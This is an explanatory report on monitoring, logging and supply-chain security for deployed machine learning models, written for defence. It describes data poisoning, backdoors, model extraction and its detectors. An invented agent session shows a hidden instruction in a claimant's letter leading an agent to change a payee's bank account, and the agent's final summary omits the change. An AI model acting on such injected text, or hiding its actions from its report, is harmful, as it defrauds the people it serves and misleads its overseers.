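# Monitoring, logging and supply-chain security for machine learning models and datasets

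## Where a machine learning model can be attacked

Machine learning models are programs whose behaviour comes from data. A developer chooses an architecture, which fixes the calculations the program performs. Training then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit the training examples. Few organisations do all of this themselves. Many download and adapt a pretrained model, which is one that another party has trained. Others send queries over the internet to a model on another company's servers.

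The operator of a deployed model, who runs it and can see its traffic, has two security problems. People who query the model may be copying it or using it for harm, and someone may have tampered with the model or its training data before either reached the operator. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, links the range of possible attacks to the fact that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build applications on it. It sorts attackers by what they control, which may be some of the training data, the weights, the documents a model reads while it runs, or only the queries they send.

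### From collected data to a public API

A developer might train a language model on web pages and publish it. An insurer could then download the model, train it further on old correspondence (fine-tuning), and have it answer questions about claims through an API, an interface that lets other programs send it queries.

An attacker can tamper with a model's data before training begins. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of text, far more than any staff could read. Publishers of web datasets may distribute a list of addresses for others to download from. When a domain on the list expires, an attacker can buy it and put new content at the old address. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which concludes a US research programme on hidden behaviour in models, describes this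 attack, which requires no access to the model. People who write or rate example answers for a developer have a similar opportunity later in the process. Such data poisoning can make the model fail on a chosen subject or plant a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a chosen input, the trigger, is present.

One defence is the hash, a short value that a program computes from a file and that changes if any byte of the file changes. If the publisher lists a hash beside each page's address, the developer can recompute it after downloading the page and discard the page if the hashes differ. This check does not detect text that was already poisoned when the publisher computed the hash.

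Anyone who has access to the developer's machines, or who writes the software on them, can interfere during training. In 2024 an attacker compromised a published AI library so that installing it also installed cryptocurrency-mining malware, according to NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance that the cyber agencies of eight countries released jointly in March 2026. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) cites a 2022 case in which a compromised dependency of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, let the attacker steal login keys. Such keys may give an attacker access to the model's weights. The developer may also be the attacker, since anyone can train a backdoor into a model and publish it under an attractive description.

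The finished model goes to a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where people download models and datasets. *Sentry* (2025), which proposes a system for authenticating models as they load, considers attackers who alter the file on its way to the hub or from the hub to the insurer, break into the hub, or change the copy on the insurer's own storage. What an attacker gains depends partly on the file's format. Some formats can carry code that runs as soon as someone loads the model, which may give the attacker control of the whole machine, while others only let the attacker change the weights. An attacker may also not need to change the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* describes an attacker who takes a harmless model, alters the scripts and settings around it, and uploads the package again, so a check that covers only the weights file will pass.

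A hash on the download page offers little protection against an attacker who controls the page, because they can replace both the file and the hash. A signature addresses this by proving cryptographically that the holder of a given key or identity vouched for a given hash. An intruder at the hub cannot produce that signature without the key.

Fine-tuning on the insurer's own letters creates another opening for attack, because outsiders may have written some of them to manipulate the model. Fine-tuning can also leave inherited faults in place. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training. Faults can therefore pass from a base model to the models built on it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) followed 16,977 Hugging Face models that a scanning service had flagged for unsafe files or hidden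 functions, and found that 136 of them had served as the base for 419 further models. Only 43 of those 419 were themselves flagged, but the other 376 are not necessarily safe, since most of the derivatives in the one family the study examined closely had never been scanned.

Exposing a model through an API lets outsiders attempt model extraction, in which they query the model and train their own on its answers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which each batch of answers helps the attacker choose more informative queries, so fewer are needed in total. Vassilev and colleagues report proofs that exact extraction is impossible and that even a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive, but attackers seldom need more than a model that performs about as well on the same tasks. They can also study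 the copy in private, for instance to find inputs that would fool the original.

A user can misuse the deployed model without copying it, by trying to get it to produce what its restrictions forbid, such as help with a fraud. Anyone who writes a document the model reads while it works can also hide instructions in the text. For example, a claimant could hide them in a letter to the insurer.

### Three operators and what each can check

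A developer that serves its own model can observe more than anyone else, because it holds the weights, the training records and every query and answer, and can compare a suspicious account with all the others. It cannot know what happened to a web page before its crawler arrived. It may also be unable to tell users apart when the customer is another business, since thousands of people may share a single account. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* therefore recommends that these customers attach a safety identifier to each request, a hash of the end user's name or email address, so that OpenAI can trace abuse to one person without receiving the name.

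A company that builds on another firm's API is only partly an operator. It sees its own users' traffic and probably knows more about those users than the provider does. But it never receives the weights, so it cannot hash or scan them, and it cannot be sure which model is answering. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines the case of a provider that bills for one model and serves another without saying so. The customer has to judge which model it is getting from the returned text, which sometimes comes with probabilities. Resellers make the problem worse, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) collects evidence of undisclosed downgrades and model switches at gateways that offer several vendors' models through one address.

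Responsibility is also split between the provider and the customer here. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI blocks the identifier of a user who has clearly broken its policies, but the customer has to stop that user from opening a new account. Otherwise, the block achieves very little. NCSC New Zealand warns that unclear sharing of responsibility with third parties can leave gaps in security, and recommends setting out each party's responsibilities in the contract.

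The insurer, which hosts downloaded weights, is in nearly the opposite position. It can hash the files, verify signatures, scan for hidden code, test the model for odd behaviour and log every query. But it did not see the training data and usually has only the developer's description of it. The developer sees none of the insurer's traffic, so it cannot watch for abuse on the insurer's behalf. Extraction is less of a concern for the insurer because the base model is already public and only the fine-tuning is worth stealing.

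Developers do not always check where a model came from, even when they can. Nguyen and colleagues found 22.1% of their flagged models referenced in public code on GitHub, across 5,040 projects. When they mined the recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used such models, they found no step that verified a model's origin. The figures need some care, because a scanner can flag a model wrongly and the most referenced model was one that Hugging Face keeps for testing. These caveats do not readily explain the absence of checks. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that organisations that cannot verify a model treat it as an untrusted component and design the application to limit the damage a malicious output can do.

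### Why most alarms are false

All three operators can monitor at least some traffic, and they use detectors to do so. A detector computes a score for a traffic window, which is a fixed number of queries from one or more accounts, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold that the operator chooses. Many detectors use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A program can therefore measure how much a batch of queries differs in meaning from ordinary ones.

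Two rates describe a detector's performance. The true positive rate, T, is the share of attacks that it flags, and the false positive rate, F, is the share of harmless windows that it flags. An analyst looking at an alarm wants to know something else, namely how likely this particular alarm is to be real. That depends also on π, the share of all windows that are attacks:

share of alarms that are real = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

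The numerator is the share of all windows that are attacks and raise an alarm. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but raise an alarm.

In a hypothetical example, an operator examines 10,000 windows, of which 10 are attacks, so π is 0.001. The detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, so it flags 9 of the 10 attacks and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless windows. Of the roughly 109 alarms, 9 are real, or 8.3%. Raising the true positive rate to 100% would increase that share to only 9.1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% instead would increase it to 47%.

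*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this argument to a small computer network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, its false alarm rate had to be as low as 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% were real. Axelsson thought staff would learn to ignore the system well before the percentage fell that low, though he had to rely on studies of power stations and paper mills for evidence.

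How bad the problem is for a deployed model depends on π, which nobody knows well. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes that 8% of queries are malicious. At that rate, if a detector is right 90% of the time on both malicious and benign queries, 44% of its alarms are real. The paper acknowledges that the 8% is only a proxy for the behaviour it sets out to predict. Published test results are a poor guide here because benchmarks contain far more misuse than real traffic does (*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, 2026). π also depends on what is counted, since a campaign that sends a million queries from five accounts is a large share of the queries but a tiny share of the accounts.

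F also varies with the traffic. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each of its monitors to flag 1% of one collection of harmless chat messages, and the same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of another. In the invented example, a false positive rate of 3.6% would mean that 2.4% of alarms were real. An operator therefore has to measure the rate on its own traffic, and measure it again when the traffic changes. In practice, operators often set the threshold according to how many harmless cases their reviewers have time to read, and accept whatever true positive rate results.

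An alarm is still useful. In the example, it raised the probability of an attack from 0.1% to 8.3%, which is the starting point for any further check on the flagged windows. If a second check had the same two rates and its errors were independent of the detector's, 89% of the windows flagged by both would be attacks. That figure is an upper end, because real detectors rarely err independently: an unusual but innocent user tends to set off several of them. The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence. More than 99.9% of windows without an alarm are harmless, but attacks are so rare that the share would be almost as high for a detector that never flagged anything.

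### Inferring intent and comparing objects

Operators who monitor a model have to infer users' intent from their behaviour. Ten thousand varied questions in a week may come from a competitor training a copy, a university group running a benchmark or a company testing the model before it buys, and all three can look similar in the logs. The operator can only estimate how likely an attack is, then revise that estimate with more evidence, such as payment details or the customer's reply to an email.

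A provenance check compares an object with a claim about it. The developer states that the file with a certain hash is its model, and the insurer computes the hash of the file it downloaded. The check requires no judgement about motives, and for practical purposes it has no error rate to estimate, because the hashes either match or differ. A difference may have an innocent cause, such as an interrupted download or an unannounced update, and a match is only as reliable as the developer's claim. NCSC New Zealand cautions that hashes and signatures verify integrity only against the source and don't detect changes made before publication. If the insurer's file matches the developer's signed hash, the insurer has the developer's model, including any backdoor that an attacker inserted during training through a bought-up web domain.

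## What to log around a deployed model

A log is a file or database to which a system adds a record whenever something happens. Detectors scan it continuously for suspicious patterns. Investigators read it after an incident, sometimes months later, and often with questions nobody anticipated when setting up the system. Operators usually can't recover a field they never recorded, so they have to choose what to log before they know what they will be looking for.

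### The fields of a useful record

An account identifier shows which customer sent a query. Payment details and network addresses can connect accounts that one person opened under different names, but network addresses are weak evidence because a whole office may share one and anyone can rent others. If the customer is a business, the record should also include an identifier for the end user, such as the hashed email address that OpenAI recommends. An ordinary hash gives an email address little protection because anyone who obtains the log can hash a list of known email addresses and look for matches. A keyed hash prevents this by also using a secret that the operator stores elsewhere.

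Timestamps give the order and rate of queries. The operator has to synchronise its servers' clocks, or a tool may appear to have run before the request that started it.

An operator can attach a model name such as "claims-v3" to a new file at any time, so a hash of the weights is needed to identify the file. An investigator can then load the same model and repeat the query. To repeat it closely, they also need the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) and the sampling settings, which control how random the choice of each word is. A customer of someone else's API can record only the model name that the provider returns.

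Prompts and outputs are the most informative part of the log and also the most sensitive. If an operator keeps the full text, it can run newly developed detectors on old traffic. Hashes alone let it confirm that a disputed prompt is the one the model received, but not search for variants of a known attack, because similar prompts have unrelated hashes. Token counts reveal much less about the user and still help detect extraction by showing how much text an account is collecting.

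Many operators also run safeguards, which are filters or classifiers that score a prompt or an output for signs of misuse. If operators log the score as well as the decision to block, they can work out how many more alarms a lower threshold would have raised. They can compare scores over time only if they also log the classifier's version.

Logs for agents need more fields. An agent is a model that a program allows to act through tools, such as a search engine or a payments database, often over many steps. The log should contain the arguments the model passed to each tool and the result the tool returned, because the result becomes part of the model's next input and an outsider may have written it. Each record should also identify its parent, the step that started it.

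### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs report their activity, so one analysis tool can read records from many systems. Its semantic conventions fix the names and meanings of the fields in those records. The basic record is a span, which covers one operation and holds the operation's start and end times, the span's own identifier and the identifier of its parent span. All the spans of one request form a trace.

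OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for each model call and another for each tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for creating and running agents. Each field has a requirement level, and software leaves out "opt-in" fields unless someone switches them on.

| Information | OpenTelemetry field | Level |
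|---|---|---|
| Provider | `gen_ai.provider.name` | Required |
| Conversation | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Required when available |
| Model requested | `gen_ai.request.model` | Required when available |
| Model that answered | `gen_ai.response.model` | Recommended |
| Token counts | `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Recommended |
| Prompt and output | `gen_ai.input.messages`, `gen_ai.output.messages` | Opt-in |
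| Name of the tool | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended |
| Tool arguments and result | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Opt-in |
| Name of the agent | `gen_ai.agent.name` | Required when available |

OpenTelemetry's standard fields for a model call do not include the account, the payment method, the user's network address or a hash of the weights, so an operator that wants to log these has to add its own fields. OpenTelemetry also warns that the recorded provider may differ from the real one, because the fields describe the call using the information available to the calling program.

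OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines an event for the result of evaluating an output, with a name, a score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", and the identifier of the response. Its examples concern quality, such as relevance, but an operator could also use the event for safeguard scores, such as those from a misuse classifier, which have no dedicated field. The operator would have to add the classifier's version and threshold.

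Software that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions does not record prompts, outputs or system instructions by default. Developers can choose to record them in the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable mainly for testing, or in a separate store, with only a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends the separate store for production systems that handle sensitive data or large volumes, since the operator can then let engineers see the timings without seeing the conversations.

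Sampling can also leave gaps, because many operators save money by keeping only a fraction of their traces. If an operator keeps one trace in a hundred at random, the log has a 99% chance of missing any particular attack. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that software should supply at the start of a span so that a sampler can decide what to keep. The list includes the model and the server but not the account, so a sampler cannot keep everything from a suspicious customer unless the operator adds the account.

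OpenTelemetry's GenAI conventions are still changing. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 so that they could develop faster. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article from a company that sells software for routing model traffic, reports that the new repository still labelled them "Development" on 21 August and had no official release. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37, for example, replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry says older software should keep using the old names by default, so two programs in the same company may label the same fact differently. A detection rule that searches for only one name will miss records that use the other, without producing an error. Wang recommends pinning the version in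 use and testing what the software emits.

### An agent session, record by record

Suppose the insurer from the previous section gives its claims staff an agent, and a claimant has hidden an instruction in a letter. The invented records below describe one session. They use OpenTelemetry's names for the operations and include the fields the insurer had to add.

| No. | Parent | Time | Operation | Details |
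|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 10:02:11 | `invoke_agent` | claims_agent, started by employee E22 to summarise claim 4471 and draft a reply |
| 2 | 1 | 10:02:12 | `execute_tool` | read_letter for claim 4471. Result: the letter, with a hidden line asking for payment to a new bank account |
| 3 | 1 | 10:02:13 | `chat` | claims-v3, weights 9f3a…, 1,900 tokens in, 60 out, manipulation score 0.31. Output: a request that payments_agent change the account |
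| 4 | 1 | 10:02:15 | `invoke_agent` | payments_agent |
| 5 | 4 | 10:02:15 | `chat` | claims-v3, weights 9f3a…, 140 tokens in, 35 out. Output: a call to update_account |
| 6 | 4 | 10:02:16 | `execute_tool` | update_account for claim 4471, with the new account number. Result: updated |
| 7 | 1 | 10:02:18 | `chat` | claims-v3, weights 9f3a…, 2,050 tokens in, 180 out. Output: a summary and a draft reply, neither of which mentions the change |

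Weeks later, the insurer finds that it has paid a stranger. An investigator starts at record 6, follows the parent links through record 4 to record 1, then reads the steps before the handover. Record 3 contains the model's request for the change, and record 2 shows why the model made it.

If the insurer had kept the OpenTelemetry defaults, the log would contain no prompts, outputs, tool arguments or tool results. The investigator would know that E22 started the agent, and that the agent read a letter and then used the tool that changes bank accounts. The log would not show whether E22 asked for the change, the model made a mistake, or the letter contained an instruction. The token count would offer a hint at best. If a letter of that length normally produces an input of about 800 tokens, an input of 1,900 suggests that it included text the employee could not see.

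Without the parent links, record 6 shows a change of bank account with no apparent cause. The time stamps would narrow the search, but if the system was handling 200 claims in the same minute, they would not show which letter was responsible. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, advises that the calling agent record the handover and that each agent use its own name in the records of its steps. Steps without a name appear as "Unknown" in Honeycomb's product, so the investigator could not tell whether claims_agent or payments_agent had acted.

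The score in record 3 shows that the safeguard ran and rated the input below the insurer's threshold. Without the score, the investigator could not tell whether the safeguard had run or crashed. The insurer can also search for other sessions with similar scores and may find more letters from the same claimant. The weight hash helps the insurer test a repair on the right model. If its engineers have since given the name claims-v3 to a newly trained file, repeating the session under that name tests the wrong one.

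Which records the insurer has also depends on where it collects them. Many companies send their model traffic through a gateway, a program that sits between their applications and the models. Wang points out that a gateway does not record tools and planning steps that run inside the application. Here it would capture records 3, 5 and 7. A provider that served the model over an API would see the same three calls. It would receive the letter as part of the input for record 3, but it would not learn that anyone had changed a bank account.

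### Making changes to the log detectable

An intruder who can write to the log can remove the evidence of what they did, and so can an employee or the operator itself. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the records, H a hash function, and ‖ the operation of joining two pieces of data end to end. Starting from a fixed value h₀, the system computes for each new record

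h_i = H(h_{i−1} ‖ r_i)

Each value therefore depends on every record up to that point. If someone edits record 3 of the session, h₃ changes, and so does every later value, because each is calculated from the one before it. An auditor who recomputes the chain finds that the results no longer match the stored ones.

This protects the log only if the attacker cannot replace the stored values. H is public and fast, so anyone with write access can edit record 3, recompute h₃ to h₇ and leave a consistent chain. Deleting records from the end is even easier because nothing needs recomputing. If an intruder removes records 6 and 7, the first five still form a valid chain.

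The remedy is to send the latest hash, with the number of records, to someone the attacker cannot influence. If an outside party holds h₇ and the number 7, then to change the log undetected an attacker would need to find different records that produce the same h₇, which is computationally infeasible for a modern hash function. A separate storage account with its own passwords is enough to stop an ordinary intruder, but not the operator, who may have the strongest motive to alter the log after an accident or during a lawsuit. The copy should therefore go to an auditor, a customer or a public time-stamping service. The recipient learns practically nothing about the conversations from the hash.

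The size of the remaining gap depends on how often the operator sends the hash. If the operator sends it every hour, on the hour, an intruder who acts at 10:02 has 58 minutes to rewrite the new records. The chain also cannot show that a record was true when the system wrote it, or that the system wrote every record it should have. OpenTelemetry (2026) notes that an empty dashboard may mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. A simple precaution is to add a short record every minute, even when there is no traffic, so that missing records are easy to notice.

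Checking a single record against the latest hash is slow because the auditor needs all the records that follow it. The operator can instead build a Merkle tree by hashing the records in pairs, hashing the results in pairs, and continuing until one hash remains. In a log of a million records, the proof for any one record is then about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. The operator also doesn't have to show the auditor other customers' records.

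Privacy law may require an operator to delete prompts, but deleting text from a record in a hash chain would break the chain. The operator can avoid this by storing the text of each prompt, p, outside the chain with a random number, s, and putting only the hash H(s ‖ p) in the record. Deleting both p and s then leaves the chain valid, and nobody can use the remaining hash to check guesses at the prompt. If the operator kept s, someone could use it to test guesses against the hash, and short prompts are easy to guess.

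### Privacy, retention and leaks

People tell chatbots about their health, their finances and their employers' plans, so a complete log is a valuable target. In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that was open to the internet without a password. Fortune (2025) reports that they found it within minutes of starting to look. They could run any database query from a browser. One table held more than a million log entries dating from 6 January, with chat histories and API keys in plain text. A column called `span_name` suggests that these were tracing records of the kind described above.

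According to Wiz, access to the database gave full control over its operations, so an attacker could probably have altered the records as well as read them. The logged keys increased the danger because a key in a log may give access to other systems. There is rarely a good reason to log a key, since a keyed hash of it is enough to show which key someone used. Storing conversations separately would have limited what this table exposed, but a separate store with no password would have left them just as exposed.

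Deleting records sooner reduces what a leak can expose, but it also limits what the operator can detect. If an operator deletes everything after 30 days, it never has more than a month of records from a three-month copying campaign. One compromise is to delete the text early and keep account identifiers, times, token counts and scores for longer. These still show who used the model and when, which can be revealing if, for example, the service offers advice on addiction.

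Some business customers go further and negotiate zero-retention contracts, under which the provider keeps no prompts or outputs after it has answered. The provider can still run a classifier while the text is in memory and, if the contract allows it, store the score. But an analyst cannot read the flagged conversation to check an alarm, and has to ask the customer or act on the score alone. In the previous section's example, only 8.3% of alarms were real. The provider also cannot search old traffic when it learns of a new attack.

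Redaction removes sensitive details before the system writes the record. OpenTelemetry provides a hook that lets the operator's own code alter the text before it is logged. Pattern matching finds card numbers and email addresses fairly reliably, but it tends to miss a sentence about someone's illness. Redaction can also destroy evidence. In the claims session, a filter that blanked out bank account numbers would have hidden where the money went. Replacing each number with a keyed hash would still let the insurer see whether the same account appeared in other claims. Some operators store automated summaries instead of full conversations, which may also lose detail.

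The schema does not specify which systems may record text, what they filter out, where the records may go, how long they stay there or who can read them. Wang advises operators to write down these decisions before they switch on content capture.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, and Annex I covers products already subject to EU safety law, such as lifts and toys. A system that set health insurance prices would therefore fall under Annex III, but a general assistant for claims staff probably wouldn't fall under either annex. The EU had planned to apply these duties to Annex III systems from August 2026 but postponed them that year. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for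 Annex I, according to the copy of *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Article 12 requires the system to be designed so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's edition of the article, lists what the recorded events must help with: recognising when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring it after sale, and monitoring its operation. The article specifies what the records must contain only for remote biometric identification, where they include the start and end of each use and the input that led to a match.

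Both the provider and the deployer of a system must keep its logs. Under the Act, the provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise. The deployer uses the system in its work, and the appliedAI Institute notes that Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for it. An insurer that built its own pricing system from downloaded weights could be both provider and deployer. As a financial institution, it might also have to keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

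When the provider and deployer are separate companies, the provider must explain to the deployer how to collect, store and interpret the logs, according to datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog. The provider must also give the authorities access to the logs during an inquiry.

The Act leaves most of the choices in this section to the operator. Article 12 does not mention prompts, hash chains or copies held by outsiders, so an operator could probably comply with records that contain no conversation text, as long as those records serve the purposes the article lists. A zero-retention contract may be compatible with the six-month rule if the system still logs events such as errors, model versions and safeguard decisions. The duties do not yet apply, so it is unknown how strictly regulators will interpret those purposes.

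## Detecting model extraction from the queries

An operator that logs queries can search them for signs of model extraction. The signs depend on how attackers copy a model, and their methods have changed considerably since researchers first described such attacks.

### From solving equations to training on answers

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues showed that an attacker could calculate the exact weights of some simple models, such as logistic regression. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues explain in *PRADA* (2018) that the attack used the probabilities that APIs returned with their answers. Suppose an insurer uses logistic regression to estimate the probability that a claim is fraudulent. The model multiplies each feature of the claim by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a number z, and returns the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). An attacker who sees p can calculate z = ln(p/(1 −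 p)), so each query gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. If the model has 20 features, 21 suitable queries are enough to find them all. The method does not work on deep neural networks, whose outputs depend on their weights in a much more complicated way.

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues used algebra to recover the last layer of commercial language models. This layer multiplies a list of internal numbers by a fixed matrix to produce logits, which are scores for every token that could come next. If a model has 100,000 possible tokens but only 4,000 internal numbers, its lists of logits can vary in only 4,000 independent directions. An attacker who collects somewhat more than 4,000 lists can count those directions and work out the matrix, except for an unknown change of coordinates. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API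 Access* (2026) describes this result as a qualitative leap. OpenAI and Google responded to the attack by changing their APIs to make full lists of logits harder to reconstruct.

Withholding logits does little to prevent distillation, because the attacker can train a student model on the text of the answers. *Identified-Set Geometry* cites the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as evidence that a model can learn to reason from another model's written reasoning alone. In earlier work on image classifiers, Juuti and colleagues found that a copy trained only on the original model's chosen labels predicted almost as accurately as one trained on its probabilities.

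Operators have to look for extraction in the queries, which can take many forms. CleverHans' *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (2020) argues that an attacker's strategy should depend on the reason for copying the model. Someone who wants a medical chatbot will ask a wide range of medical questions, while someone who wants to fool an image classifier will send images that are hard for the classifier to tell apart.

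### Detectors built for images

Juuti and colleagues designed their detector, PRADA, for image classifiers, when attackers had few real images. An attacker might start with ten photographs of each kind of road sign and make more by altering the pixels of each photograph by a fixed step, in a direction calculated from their unfinished copy of the model. These artificial images lie at unnaturally regular distances from the originals, whereas Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an ordinary customer's images to roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve.

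PRADA processes the queries of each account as follows:

1. The model assigns the new image to a class, such as "stop sign".
2. PRADA measures the distance from the new image to the nearest earlier image in that class, and stores the result. To save memory, it keeps only earlier images that are reasonably far apart.
3. Once it has more than 100 distances, it discards any that are over three standard deviations from the mean and tests whether the rest fit a normal distribution.
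4. It raises an alarm if the fit is worse than a threshold, δ.

The test in the third step is the Shapiro-Wilk test, which computes

W = (Σ aᵢd₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (dᵢ − d̄)²

where d₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in order of size, d̄ is their mean, and the constants aᵢ come from the values expected in an ordered sample from a normal distribution. W is close to 1 when the fit is good and falls as it gets worse.

PRADA caught all three attacks that Juuti and colleagues tried on a model that classifies handwritten digits, with no false alarms at a detection threshold of δ = 0.96. It caught two of them within 130 queries and the third after 5,560, though the third attack also learned slowly. On a traffic-sign model, the threshold that produced no false alarms, 0.87, missed one of four attacks. Raising it to 0.94 caught that attack after 440 queries with a false positive rate of 0.1%, but this rate excludes a test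 that simulated a car photographing the same sign as it approached. The successive photographs were so alike that PRADA raised many false alarms, and Juuti and colleagues concluded that it might not be reliable in every deployment. Most of their other simulated customers sent images picked at random from a dataset, which real customers rarely do.

PRADA also examines each account separately, so an attacker with enough accounts can avoid detection. Juuti and colleagues estimated that an attacker with a single account would have to add three to ten harmless-looking queries for every useful one.

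SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner published in 2021, also relies on attackers' habit of altering earlier images. It uses an encoder, a model that computes embeddings, to count the pairs of nearly identical queries from an account, and raises an alarm if there are too many. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, report that in its original tests on images SEAT flagged fewer than 0.05% of harmless accounts and forced attackers who adapted to it to use 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts.

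Neither PRADA nor SEAT worked when Liu and colleagues applied them to text. Both detectors flagged harmless users about as often as attackers, so an operator could infer almost nothing from an alarm. PRADA flagged 49.0% of the attackers' query streams and 51.6% of the harmless ones, while SEAT flagged 15.0% of attackers and 14.3% of harmless users.

The likely reason is that someone copying a language model can use plentiful real text, such as sentences from Wikipedia or questions from a published test, and doesn't need to make altered copies. Their traffic may even contain fewer near-duplicates than that of ordinary users, who often rephrase a question that the model answered badly. In a later test, Liu and colleagues let an adapted version of SEAT raise alarms for unusually few similar pairs as well as unusually many. Its average detection rate rose from 33.9% to 78.2%, while its false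 positive rate rose from 7.0% to 13.0%.

### Comparing a window with past traffic

Liu and colleagues' own detector ignores the order of the queries. It tests whether the mixture of topics and phrasing in a window of traffic differs from that of past harmless traffic. It measures the difference with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), an existing statistical method for comparing two sets of data.

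The detector first computes an embedding of each query. It then needs a measure of similarity between two embeddings x and y, for which it uses

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

This equals 1 if the embeddings are identical and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows. The value of σ sets how quickly the similarity falls. Liu and colleagues average the results for four values of σ, which they base on the typical distance between harmless queries. For a window with m queries, x₁ to xₘ, and a reference batch of n harmless queries, y₁ to yₙ, the detector computes

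MMD² = [1/(m(m−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first term is the average similarity between two queries in the window, and the second is the same average for the reference batch. The third subtracts twice the average similarity between a query in the window and one in the reference batch. If both sets of queries come from the same kind of traffic, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If an attacker's window consists mostly of algebra problems, the average similarity might be 0.62 within the window, 0.50 within the reference batch and 0.48 between them, giving 0.62 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.16.

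Liu and colleagues set the threshold by comparing 1,000 pairs of harmless batches and taking the value that 95% of the scores fell below. They needed no examples of attacks, so the detector can in principle catch new extraction methods. The detector compares each new window with 20 reference batches and raises an alarm if the average score exceeds the threshold.

Changing the number of reference batches changes the false positive rate, even if the threshold stays the same. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, Liu and colleagues measured false alarms on 5.3% of harmless windows when they compared each window with a single reference batch, close to the expected 5%, but only 0.3% when they used 20 batches. Averaging over the batches removes much of the random variation from a window's score, while the threshold still comes from single comparisons, which vary more.

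### How well it worked in tests

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on 14 pairs of datasets, each with one source of attack queries and one of harmless queries. The attack queries came from four published extraction methods and included medical questions, reading-comprehension questions inside a fixed template, and text from Wikipedia. The harmless sources included medical conversations with a chatbot, film reviews and news stories. For each pair, they tested windows of 1,500 queries, with 50 windows containing only harmless queries, 50 containing only attack queries and 50 at each of four mixtures. They ran the procedure with three random seeds.

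They also adapted six earlier methods to score windows of text: PRADA, SEAT, Mahalanobis distance, DATE, pseudo-energy and CAP. Mahalanobis distance measures how far queries lie from the centre of past harmless traffic, relative to how much that traffic normally varies in each direction. DATE is a model trained to detect words that don't belong in a text. Pseudo-energy clusters harmless queries and measures how badly new ones fit the clusters, and CAP measures how much of the embedding space the queries cover. The table gives the share of windows that each method flagged, averaged over the 14 pairs.

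| Detector | Harmless windows | 5% hostile | 10% hostile | 25% hostile | 50% hostile | All hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 91.9% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| DATE | 12.5% | 39.7% | 56.7% | 86.1% | 95.0% | 99.3% |
| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 93.2% | 97.9% | 100.0% |
| Pseudo-energy | 14.3% | 54.0% | 66.7% | 74.5% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
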